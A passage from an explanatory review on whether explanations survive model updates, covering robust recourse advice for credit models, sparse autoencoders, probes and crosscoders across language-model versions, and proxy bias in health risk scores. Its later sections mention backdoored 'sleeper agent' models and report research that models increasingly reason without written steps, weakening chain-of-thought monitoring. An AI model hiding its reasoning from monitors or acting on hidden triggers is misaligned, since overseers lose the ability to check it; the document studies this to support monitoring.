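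Upadhyay and colleagues prove an upper limit on the extra change that ROAR's advice can require, but the limit is very loose. At 95% confidence, one term in it alone is 1.22 times the greatest distance between any two people in the data.

ROAR also has trouble with neural networks. It calculates the worst change for a linear model, so it first uses LIME to fit a linear approximation near the applicant. On German Credit, 22% of ROAR's advice for the neural network didn't work even under the old version. In *RoCourseNet*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2022) blame the approximation for such failures. Their program shifts the training records instead of the weights. It moves each person's inputs slightly in the direction that most harms the advice, then trains the model for a few steps on the altered records. A second network, trained alongside the model, learns to give advice that still works after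 the shift. On three real-world datasets, more than 96% of its advice remained valid after the data shifted, about 10% better than rival methods.

### Training the model and the advice together

Joint training lets a lender choose a model partly for the advice it permits. *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (Meyer, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three equally accurate linear models that differ only in their cutoff. For the same refused person, one model permits no advice that would still work after a given change in the weights. The other two permit such advice, and with one of them the advice takes less effort to follow. The paper's method, VeriTraCER, trains a classifier and an advice-giving network together and rewards both for advice that still works after such changes.

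VeriTraCER can also prove that advice is safe. It replaces each weight with a range and calculates the lowest score that any combination could produce. If the toy loan model's weights range from 1.9 to 2.1 and from 0.9 to 1.1, an applicant with an income of $49,000 and a history rating of 3 scores between 12.01 and 13.59, so she passes with any weights in those ranges. In a network with several layers, the calculated range of scores is wider than the true one. VeriTraCER may therefore fail to certify safe advice, but it never certifies advice that would fail under a model within the weight ranges.

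It certified 70% of the advice on HELOC, 81% on Taiwanese credit-card records and 97% on data from online courses. The figure in the paper's conclusion, "typically over 90%", fits only the online-course result. ROAR's advice for ordinary networks received no certificates on any of the three datasets.

To test real changes over time, Meyer, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned networks on newer data. VeriTraCER's advice still worked in 98.7% of cases on fetal heart recordings and 99.5% on the World Health Organization's life-expectancy data, compared with 57% and 88% for ROAR's. But the figures for CounterNet, an earlier joint-training method without the verification, were 98.1% and 96.7%, so most of the improvement over ROAR doesn't depend on verification. It may come from joint training or from recommending larger changes. On the life-expectancy data, VeriTraCER's advice was about seven times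 as far from the original input as ROAR's, and CounterNet's was about five times as far.

The certificates are valid only if the new weights stay within the chosen ranges. That is plausible after fine-tuning for about 20 passes, as in this test, but much less so when a lender retrains from scratch with new random weights.

### Advice with a stated chance of lasting

Stępka and colleagues replace the worst case with a probability. In their method, BetaRCE, the lender first chooses which changes to prepare for, such as a new random seed or a resampled training set. It then trains 32 models with such changes and counts how many would approve an applicant who followed the advice. BetaRCE adjusts the advice until the lender can be 95% confident that at least 90% of all such models would approve the applicant. By their formula, a 90% guarantee requires approval from all 32 models, while 30 are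 enough for an 80% guarantee.

The method uses the same 32 models for every applicant, which limits the computation needed. It works with any type of model, and a lender can explain a 90% guarantee to a customer more easily than a limit on changes to the model's weights.

The main method they tested against was RobX, which also starts from another program's advice. RobX generates artificial cases around the advice, scores them with the current model alone, and moves the advice until the surrounding scores are high and even enough. Stępka and colleagues object that RobX relies on the current model's probabilities being accurate and needs tuning for each dataset. The table shows their results for neural networks on HELOC.

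| Method | Distance, new seed | Still works, new seed | Distance, resampled data | Still works, resampled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | 2.78 | 75% | 2.78 | 79% |
| BetaRCE, 90% guarantee | 2.91 | 90% | 4.50 | 88% |
| RobX, stronger setting | 3.94 | 96% | 3.94 | 96% |

When the model was retrained with a new seed, BetaRCE's advice survived at the promised 90% rate, and applicants had to change little more than they did with Growing Spheres. When it was retrained on resampled data, BetaRCE fell slightly short of its guarantee, while RobX's advice survived more often and required less change. ROAR did badly in the same comparison even after a search for good settings, with only 59% of its HELOC advice surviving a new seed.

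BetaRCE's guarantee covers only the model changes that the lender considered. Resampling last year's records cannot simulate a recession, and next year's data isn't available yet. All applicants also face the same new version of the model, so even with a 90% guarantee, an unusual version could invalidate most of the advice at once, rather than the advice to one applicant in ten.

### Repairing advice as the model changes

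Robust methods mostly account for one limited update. In *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026) tested advice on models that learn continuously. They trained each model on 1,000 artificial records, generated advice with RobX, then updated the model on 2,000 more records while the true rule gradually changed.

For a logistic regression on a stream called Rotating Hyperplane, only 29% of the original advice still worked at the end. On another, SEA, all of it did. The advice began at about the same average distance from the applicants in both cases (0.50 and 0.51), so the difference came from the drift. In Rotating Hyperplane the boundary turns, whereas drift in SEA changes only the threshold that the sum of two inputs has to pass. A margin can absorb a modest change in a threshold, but a boundary that keeps turning will eventually overtake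 much of the advice. (These percentages leave out people whom the new version would approve without any change.)

Kostrzewa and colleagues propose repairing the advice. After every 10 new records, their program checks each piece of advice. If the model would now approve the original application, the program withdraws the advice. If the model would reject an application that followed the advice, or give it less than a 60% probability of approval, the program adjusts the advice by 0.05 on inputs scaled from 0 to 1.

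The direction of the move combines a correction with a pull back towards the applicant's original data. In one version of the rule, the correction points towards similar recent cases that had the desired outcome and for which the model also predicts it. Another version tests random nearby points to find where the probability rises fastest, and moves towards similar recent cases only occasionally. The correction has twice the weight of the pull, so the move still follows the correction when the two are exactly opposed. With equal weights they would cancel out, and in tests equal weights left only 79% to 85% of the advice valid, compared with over 99% at two to one.

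| Advice at the end of Rotating Hyperplane | Works | Average distance from original input |
|---|---|---|
| Original RobX advice, unchanged | 29% | 0.50 |
| RobX advice after repairs | 100% | 0.57 |
| New advice from RobX | 100% | 0.50 |
| New advice from Growing Spheres | 100% | 0.28 |

Repair made the advice work again, but the repaired advice required twice as much change as new advice from Growing Spheres. Kostrzewa and colleagues attribute the extra change to keeping the advice close to real, successful cases, which Growing Spheres doesn't attempt. New advice from RobX was just as realistic on this stream and required less change than the repaired advice. Repair's advantage is speed. With a tree-based model, 200 rounds of repairs took under 3 seconds, while running RobX once took more than 8. That might matter to a website with millions of users, but a lender is unlikely to ask applicants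 for more effort to save a few seconds of computing.

The rule also pulls the advice towards the data in the applicant's first application, even if she has since spent a year changing them. A repair helps only if she hears about it before she finishes following the old advice. Kostrzewa and colleagues call the work a proof of concept because they tested it only on simple artificial data.

### Advice can fail even if the lender freezes the model

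De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) show in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* that advice can fail even if the lender never retrains the model, because the applicant's other inputs change while she is following it. She may reach the recommended income after two years, but if her debts have grown, the same model can refuse her again. In their simulations, advice failed more often as the trends in the data grew stronger, and robust methods failed too. They propose forecasting the applicant's situation when she reapplies and choosing advice that should work then, which requires a good model of how people's circumstances change.

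Competition can also make advice stop working. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) considers decisions with a limited number of places. An applicant who follows the advice she was given may still lose a place to a stronger new candidate or to other applicants who followed theirs.

The advice can also change the next model. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine a company that screens software engineers partly by their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Suppose 80 of 100 past applicants with high activity were good engineers. The company advises 100 rejected applicants to become more active, and they use a tool that publishes trivial changes every day. If only 20 of them are good engineers, the share of good engineers among highly active applicants falls from 80% to 50%. If the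 company accepts only applicants whose predicted chance of being good is at least 60%, it would use the retrained model to reject all the highly active applicants, including skilled programmers who never needed the advice.

A master's degree is different because studying for it makes people better engineers. König and colleagues prove that advice can undermine itself when it targets effects of the quality the model predicts, or when the choice of advice depends on such effects. They recommend advising people to change only the causes of that quality. In their experiments, advice designed to improve the applicant's actual qualifications remained valid in a wide range of settings, while nearest-point advice often did not.

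This guidance also benefits the employer, which gets better engineers. But it requires knowing what causes what, and it protects only against model changes that the advice itself brings about. Changing a cause can also take longer. While an applicant completes a two-year degree, the employer might retrain its model several times for unrelated reasons.

### Whether the lender should honour old advice

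Wachter and colleagues suggested that organisations could agree by contract to give people the outcome they wanted if they met the stated terms within a set period. The lender would then check only whether the applicant had met the terms, regardless of the new version's score. Robust advice makes every applicant do more in case the boundary moves, whereas under a contract the lender gives something up only if the boundary does move.

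The cost of keeping the promise depends on why the two versions disagree. If they differ only in their random seed and are equally accurate, the lender has little reason to trust the new refusal more than the old approval, so keeping the promise should cost it little on average. The cost is higher if the old version was wrong or the economy has changed. Suppose 100 people meet their terms, and the lender expected 5% of them to default but now has good evidence that 20% will. If each default costs the lender $6,000, keeping the promise will cost about $90,000 more than it planned. The 15 additional people who default will suffer too, so keeping the promise may not help them.

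Ferrario and Loi consider a severe downturn, in which a bank that honoured all its old advice might collapse. They apply Kant's test of whether everyone could follow the same rule. If every bank kept all such promises in a crisis, there might soon be no credit for anyone, but a general practice of breaking promises also fails the test. They propose that a lender state the limits of its commitment when it gives the advice. It could set an expiry date, or say that the advice lapses if a public economic index passes a set level. If the limit depends on the bank's own losses, an independent auditor should be able to check them.

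A lender could also promise to honour its advice in a certain share of cases. Ferrario and Loi's example is a bank that expects to keep its word in 90% of cases, or 70% under named economic conditions, and offers no guarantee under others. They find it acceptable to break some promises to avoid greater harm, provided the bank announces the policy in advance and selects the cases by a rule that outsiders can audit. This tells an applicant how much to rely on the advice, but she still has to do all the work before she finds out whether the bank will keep its promise to her.

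An expiry date is clearer, provided it allows enough time. Ferrario and Loi link the date to how long the lender is confident that exceptional circumstances won't arise, which may be less time than the applicant needs to follow the advice. A six-month guarantee is no use to someone told to build up three years of credit history. A lender that cannot commit for that long should say so, or recommend something quicker.

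Ferrario and Loi also suggest that a lender could keep more of its promises by adding all its past recommendations to the new training data, each labelled with the promised outcome, so that the new version learns to approve applicants who follow them. They accept that these artificial records would distort the data, and propose standard corrections if approvals outnumber refusals too heavily. A more serious problem is that nobody has observed whether people who follow the advice repay their loans. If the old version was wrong about them, the new one would learn the same mistake and apply it to other applicants. If the lender instead recorded its promises separately and honoured them outside the model, the mistake would affect only the people who received the advice.

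## Whether tools for reading language models survive an update

A developer who wants to know how a language model works has to examine the version in use. Two common tools for this, sparse autoencoders and linear probes, are small models that researchers train on the internal activity of one version. After an update, the developer has to decide whether to keep the old tool, adjust it or train a new one.

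### How a sparse autoencoder works

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers called activations. In the small open model Gemma 3 1B, the list has 1,152 numbers. If the model stores concepts in superposition, as patterns across many neurons, one number in the list may mean little by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few features from a large set.

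It has two parts. The encoder calculates a strength for each feature and sets most of the strengths to zero. The decoder stores a direction for each feature, which is another list of 1,152 numbers, and adds the directions together in proportion to the strengths:

rebuilt activations = z<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + b

Here z is a feature's strength, d is its direction and b is a constant. Training adjusts both parts so that the rebuilt activations come close to the originals while only a few features are active. Some designs penalize the features' total strength (an L1 penalty). Others (TopK) keep a fixed number of the strongest features, such as 64, and set the rest to zero.

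Researchers don't choose the features' meanings in advance, so, as with neurons, they or a language model write a short description of the passages that activate a feature most. They then test whether the description is enough to identify such passages. They can also add the feature's direction to the model's activations, which is called steering, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

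### Two autoencoders for the same model

Autoencoders can differ a great deal even when the language model stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and the same data and changed only the random seed. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. A pair counted as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, so 0.7 allows an angle of about 45°.)

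Two autoencoders for Pythia-160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features when each had about 33,000. For Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30% with autoencoders of about 131,000 features. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the features without a counterpart had clear meanings. One responded to articles and other common words in formal legal text, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1 in testing. The closest available partner in the other autoencoder responded to punctuation and short connecting words. An auditor who trained only that autoencoder might not have found the legal feature.

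Longer training increased the overlap in features between autoencoders, while larger autoencoders overlapped less. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, which helps explain why earlier researchers found that autoencoders for GPT-2 shared over 90% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives one useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

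In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often a feature from one reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%. Many features reappeared in nearly every autoencoder, and a smaller group in almost none. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably because these autoencoders had fewer features and only the decoder directions had to match.

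The features that rarely reappeared also had less effect. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off a random selection of stable features, then four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Switching off the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions far more. Unstable features also tended to detect superficial details of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

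Individual unstable features did not reappear under another seed, but the unstable features from one seed lay mostly in a region with relatively few dimensions, and those from another seed lay in nearly the same region. Similarly, two surveyors could map the same floor with axes set at different angles, and both sets would cover the whole floor even though none of the axes matched.

This suggests that the autoencoders were dividing up real structure in different ways rather than inventing it. The instability could still be a problem for an auditor, because the experiment measured average effects and an auditor may be looking for a rare behaviour whose feature is hardly ever active. A developer who trains a new autoencoder for each version also cannot treat a missing feature as evidence that the language model has changed. As with credit models, the developer first needs to know how much would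 have changed with a new seed alone.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They pooled the features from several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates and used the ones that reappeared most often to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a standard one and had more stable features. The method requires training several autoencoders for each version.

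### Keeping the old autoencoder after an update

A developer could avoid the seed problem by freezing the old autoencoder and applying it to the new version. Any change in the features' strengths must then come from the language model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses a frozen autoencoder in this way, and *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does the same for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The second paper calculates each feature's drift by subtracting its average strength before training from its average afterwards, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.5 is a drift of +0.3.

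The number of changes to inspect may be manageable. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), fine-tuning a Qwen chat model on mathematics problems mainly shifted a small subset of features. But a frozen autoencoder can describe an update only in terms of its old features. If the update adds a new concept, the autoencoder will either leave it out of the reconstruction or spread it over old features whose descriptions don't fit.

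How well old features fit a new version varies between models. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, summarises two studies of autoencoders trained on a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and applied to the chat model that developers made from it. Kissane and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in the chat version of Mistral-7B with an autoencoder's reconstructions of them. By their measure, the chat model kept 98.85% of its predictive performance with the base model's autoencoder and 99.01% with one trained on the chat model itself. For an early Gemma model, however, the base autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

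In the other study, Galichin and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on base models reconstructed the activations of chat models 7% to 8% worse across three model families. The old features were still relevant, but they were active in different patterns. This could mislead a developer even when the reconstruction is good, because a feature's description, written for the base model, may no longer match when the feature is active.

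Sparse autoencoders can still work after some changes to the model they were trained on. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, set half of the weights in the main parts of two language models to zero, a way of reducing the computing resources a model needs. Autoencoders trained on the original models still worked on the compressed ones, though slightly less well than autoencoders trained on the compressed models.

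### Five generations of training on a model's own text

Those studies each look at a single change. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, studied what happens when changes accumulate. They had Pythia-160M and the larger Gemma-2-2B generate about 5 million tokens of text each, continued training each model on its own text, and repeated the process with each new version for five generations. To separate the effect of self-generated text from that of further training, they ran a second series from the same starting models with the same amount of training on real text.

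A frozen autoencoder did progressively worse on the self-trained Pythia than on the control. In Gemma, an early layer stayed largely stable, but the gap in a late layer was large and grew with each generation. Gupte and colleagues then fine-tuned the original autoencoder on each new version, which removed most of the reconstruction gap for both models.

Another test was whether individual features were still useful. Classifiers were trained on 35 tasks, such as identifying the language of a text or the profession of the person it described, using either the best one, two or five features or all of them. For Pythia, the classifiers with few features remained worse than the control even after the autoencoder had been fine-tuned, while those with all the features did about as well as the control. The information was still there, but it was spread over more features. Gemma showed no consistent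 loss of this kind after fine-tuning.

Gupte and colleagues explain how reconstruction and usefulness can come apart with a simplified autoencoder that has no limit on how many features are active. Suppose a model's activations vary in two perpendicular directions, with a variance of 4 in one and 1 in the other. An autoencoder with a single feature should use the first direction, and it then loses a variance of 1. If an update turns the whole pattern by an angle θ, the frozen feature loses an additional

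(4 − 1) × sin²θ

which is 0.75 for a turn of 30°. Fine-tuning removes this loss by turning the feature to match. If the update makes the activations vary more but doesn't turn them, the frozen feature remains the best choice.

Now suppose the autoencoder has two features, enough to cover both directions. The first, z<sub>1</sub>, is +1 for medical texts and −1 for others. The second, z<sub>2</sub>, is +1 or −1 for some unrelated reason, and all four combinations are equally common. Another autoencoder could use axes turned by 45°, with features

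z<sub>1</sub>′ = (z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>) / √2 and z<sub>2</sub>′ = (z<sub>2</sub> − z<sub>1</sub>) / √2

The two autoencoders reconstruct every input identically, because both pairs of axes cover the same plane. A classifier with both new features can also recover the medical label exactly, since z<sub>1</sub> = (z<sub>1</sub>′ − z<sub>2</sub>′) / √2. But a classifier with only z<sub>1</sub>′ gets a value of zero half the time, when the two old features cancel out. It does no better than chance on those inputs, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

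A real autoencoder must keep few features active, which rules out many of these rotations. The argument therefore shows that features can become less useful while reconstruction recovers, but not that they must. This is consistent with the different results for Pythia and Gemma. A developer who adapts an autoencoder to a new version of the model should retest the features' descriptions as well as the reconstruction error.

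The training in this experiment was unusually harsh. After the first round, each self-trained model learned only from its predecessor's output. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity on real text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, was 2.13 times that of its control, and Gemma's was 1.46 times. Developers do train on text from models, but few would release a version that had deteriorated this much.

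The main results are also differences between the two series, so they do not show how quickly an autoencoder becomes outdated when a developer trains on ordinary text. They do not show that larger models are safer either. Gemma's training used low-precision arithmetic that may have rounded some small weight changes to zero, and each series had only one training run.

### Linear probes on successor models

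A linear probe has a narrower use than an autoencoder, such as detecting whether a request is harmful. To build one, a researcher collects labelled examples, runs them through the language model, records the activations at one layer and trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from those activations. Like the toy loan model, the probe computes a weighted sum, in this case of a new input's activations, and flags the input if the sum is above a cutoff.

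Tsatsos trained probes on four base models using 450 prompts from the XSTest test set. The safe prompts contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?", and the unsafe ones use similar words to ask for something harmful. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model. One was a reasoning model made by distillation (fine-tuning on text written by a stronger model), and the other was the original developer's chat model.

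The table gives each probe's AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The angles measure how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt turned between the base model and its successor.

| Base model | AUC on base model | AUC on distilled model | AUC on chat model |
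|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 (turned 35°) | 0.872 (turned 34°) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 (turned 35°) | 0.925 (turned 24°) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 (turned 31°) | 0.926 (turned 17°) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 (turned 31°) | 0.938 (turned 17°) |

The largest loss in AUC was 0.011, and the angle did not predict the change. Distillation also turned 38 other directions by similar amounts, so rotations of this size were not specific to harmful requests. Tsatsos built these other directions from labels such as whether a prompt began with "How".

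Geometry explains part of the result. If the activations for safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal size, and rotation is the only change that affects the probe, the probe keeps a share of the separation between the clouds equal to the cosine of the rotation angle. At 30° that is 87%, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. The probes did better than this on the distilled models, keeping 88% to 98% of the available separation. A probe's score changes only when activations move along the probe's direction, so some of the rotation was probably in directions that did not affect the score.

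Another likely, less reassuring reason is that a probe may partly detect the wording of a prompt, which an update to the model does not change. To measure this, Tsatsos trained classifiers that used only the text. On XSTest, the best of them had an AUC of 0.728, well below the probes. On an independent set of prompts, it scored 0.640, while the base models' probes ranged from 0.669 to 0.840. The weakest probe was therefore only slightly better than the text classifier. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

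After Tsatsos moved the probes to the distilled models, the probes flagged 38% to 68% of the same harmless requests. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same while all the scores rise and more of them pass the cutoff. Tsatsos recommends resetting the cutoff for each new dataset, and these figures are a reason to reset it after each update too. Resetting it requires some labelled prompts but is less work than training a new probe.

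A probe may not work on a model built from a different base model. All eight successors started from the weights of the model on which Tsatsos had trained the probe. Tsatsos cites earlier work on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A direction that exposed the trigger worked for other sleeper agents with the same base model but not for those with a different one. A developer who trains a new base model from scratch should therefore expect to need new probes.

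Tsatsos's results are compatible with those of Gupte and colleagues. In both studies, a probe (a classifier with access to all the information at a layer) stayed accurate after the update. Single autoencoder features were less reliable, at least in Pythia. A probe is therefore safer to reuse on a new version if the developer already knows what to look for, but it doesn't help find changes that nobody thought to label.

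### Comparing two versions with a crosscoder

Model diffing means comparing the internals of two versions of a model to find what changed. One method is to train a crosscoder, a type of autoencoder, on both versions at once. Researchers run the same text through both versions, and the crosscoder calculates a single set of feature strengths from the two sets of activations. Each feature has two directions, one for rebuilding the old version's activations and one for the new version's. Because the features are shared, the developer doesn't have to match features between two separate autoencoders.

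Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used crosscoders to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. If a feature is useful only for the chat model, its direction for the base model should shrink to nothing. The usual measure is

Δ = ½ × (1 + (chat length − base length) / the larger of the two lengths)

where the lengths are those of the feature's two directions. A value of 1 means that the feature appears to belong only to the chat model, 0 means only to the base model, and ½ means equally to both. With an L1 penalty, the crosscoder found 3,176 features that appeared to belong only to the chat model. Most of them were not really specific to it, and Minder and colleagues traced the mistakes to two effects of the penalty.

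In the first, called complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a short but real direction. Suppose a concept has length 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and the penalty is 0.8 per unit of length. Training sets each length d to minimise the squared error plus the penalty. For the base model, that sum is (0.4 − d)² + 0.8d, which is smallest at d = 0. For the chat model, the best length is 0.6. Δ is therefore 1, as if the base model lacked the concept, when the true lengths would give 0.8.

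In the second, called latent decoupling, the crosscoder stores a shared concept twice, once for each version. The penalty adds the lengths together, so a single feature with a length of 1 in both versions gets the same penalty as two features, each with a length of 1 in its own version and 0 in the other. Training therefore doesn't favor the single feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of this kind whose directions were identical.

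They propose a check called latent scaling, which measures how well the chat model's direction for a feature accounts for the base model's activations. It finds the multiple of that direction that best fits each model's activations, then divides the base model's multiple by the chat model's. A truly new feature would give a ratio near 0. In the shrinkage example the ratio is 0.4, which shows that the feature was not new.

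Minder and colleagues also replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a batch of text. This limit doesn't push training to shrink useful directions, and it discourages the crosscoder from storing a concept twice, since the copies would take up two of the limited places. Most of the apparently chat-only features then proved to be genuine. They included features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own emotions, and several kinds of requests that the model refuses.

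To test whether these features affected behaviour, the researchers added them to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Adding the half of the selected features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions near the start of a response, while adding the other half closed 6%. Over whole responses, however, the activity that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much information about the difference as its features did. A list of changed features is therefore incomplete, and it doesn't distinguish a new concept from an old one that is now active in different situations.

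### Improvements in 2026

Crosscoders had previously compared only versions of the same base model, but a new release often has a different architecture. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, made comparisons between architectures easier by reserving some features for each model alone. When they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model, they found a difference they had not known about in advance, a feature in the OpenAI model that controls whether it refuses requests for copyrighted text.

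Most of the reserved features matched no meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for an initial search and then running other tests. The features also depended on the training run. In a comparison of Llama and Qwen models, a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's views appeared in Qwen in all five runs, but a feature for American exceptionalism appeared in Llama in only four. In early tests, the method also had trouble comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version, which is the more common kind of update.

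*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addresses small updates of that kind. A standard crosscoder uses most of its limited capacity for features that are common in both versions, because they reduce the error most. Delta-Crosscoder adds a training term that rewards reconstructing the difference between the two versions' activations using only features outside a shared group. It also trains partly on each version's responses to ordinary prompts, which makes small differences easier to detect.

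The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models that had been fine-tuned to have a particular fault or habit, such as giving reckless financial advice or believing that bakers preheat ovens to 450°F for cakes. For all ten, it found at least one feature linked to the change, and steering usually confirmed the link. Older crosscoders succeeded on four to six of the models. For a model that had learned to prefer cats by training on sequences of numbers, steering had weak effects on unrelated prompts.

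The older methods failed by missing real changes, although the paper calls these failures false positives. False leads are a separate problem, since usually only one of Delta-Crosscoder's top three candidates for each model affected behaviour. A developer would still have to test all three.

Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of a Llama model to check for false positives, and the method found no differences. This was an easy test, because identical copies have identical activations. A harder test would compare two versions trained on equivalent data with different seeds, since their activations would differ without any important change in behaviour. The ten test models were also easier cases than an ordinary update, because each had a specific change that the researchers already knew about.

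### The model's own written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is the easiest explanation to read, and it needs no separate tool that could go out of date. But an update can change how much of the problem-solving happens in the text rather than only in the activations.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how easily successive models can be monitored. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the researchers expected, according to the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

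One of AISI's tests uses mathematics problems that a model must solve without writing out any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the results, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes. The models that AISI had tested earlier could solve only problems estimated to take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

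In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of training at OpenAI cause such changes. Models got better at reasoning without written steps when their base models got better at predicting text, and after some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase models' control over what their written reasoning contains. The researchers regard both abilities as imperfect indicators of how well people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more capable.

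Developers want these improvements for other reasons, so an ordinary update could unintentionally make written reasoning a less complete explanation. The change might not be apparent from the text, which can remain fluent and plausible when it has less to do with how the model reached its answer. An autoencoder that no longer fits a new version, by contrast, has a higher reconstruction error.

A model that can solve a problem without written steps may still use the steps when it writes them. But those steps can be wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) checked the reasoning behind correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems and found that it was often invalid, especially on harder problems. Nothing in the experiment encouraged the models to hide anything.

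A developer could repeat a test like AISI's at each update, giving the old and new versions the same problems with and without written reasoning. If the new version needs written reasoning for fewer problems, the developer should rely less on that reasoning as an explanation and more on probes and other checks of the model's internals.

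## How a bias stays unnoticed in a working system

A bias can escape notice even when nobody updates the model. A model may pass its accuracy tests and have faithful explanations, yet still disadvantage one group. In a well-known case, a health model did so because it accurately predicted the wrong quantity.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong target

US health systems use risk scores to choose patients with complex medical needs for programmes that offer extra care. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that one widely used model predicted the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Cost and need can differ. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that, because access to care is unequal, White patients are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities, and so have higher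 costs.

Suppose a year's care costs $1,000 per chronic condition for White patients and $600 for Black patients, because Black patients get less treatment. A hospital offers extra help to anyone whose predicted cost is at least $6,000, and its model predicts every patient's cost exactly.

| | White patient | Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 6 | 6 |
| Predicted cost | $6,000 | $3,600 |
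| Actual cost | $6,000 | $3,600 |
| Prediction error | $0 | $0 |
| Offered extra help | Yes | No |

A Black patient would need ten conditions to qualify. An accuracy test compares predicted costs with actual costs, so this model would get a perfect result for both groups. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the real model also predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, so reporting its accuracy separately by race would not have revealed the problem. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, it would have passed a conventional test of predictive validity. To find the bias, someone had to compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score.

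A feature attribution would not have helped much either. If a model relies mainly on last year's bills, a faithful attribution lists them as the main reason for a low score, and few people would object to using old bills to predict new ones.

Choosing inputs for their accuracy can even create this kind of bias. Suppose the hospital in the example has equal numbers of Black and White patients who are equally sick, and its model uses only the number of conditions each patient has. The best prediction is then $800 per condition, which is $200 too low for White patients and $200 too high for Black patients. This model is wrong about nearly every bill, but it ranks patients correctly by need. If the developer adds last year's bills as an input, the model predicts costs correctly but ranks Black patients below White patients who are equally sick.

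Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the people selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* cites this result as a warning to developers. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate.

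A developer may be able to detect a bad target with little data. The study that noted the equal accuracy on costs used 1,024 patients' records, 3% of those available, with both races equally represented, to compare three possible targets: total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions. The sample was large enough to identify the least biased target. But the method can only compare recorded targets, and hospitals often have more reliable data on bills than on health.

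### Inputs that stand in for a protected trait

The hospital's model did not need race as an input, because the bills already reflected the difference in treatment. An input that carries information about a protected trait in this way is a proxy. Because of proxies, a model can still be unfair when race or sex has been removed from its inputs or has an attribution of zero.

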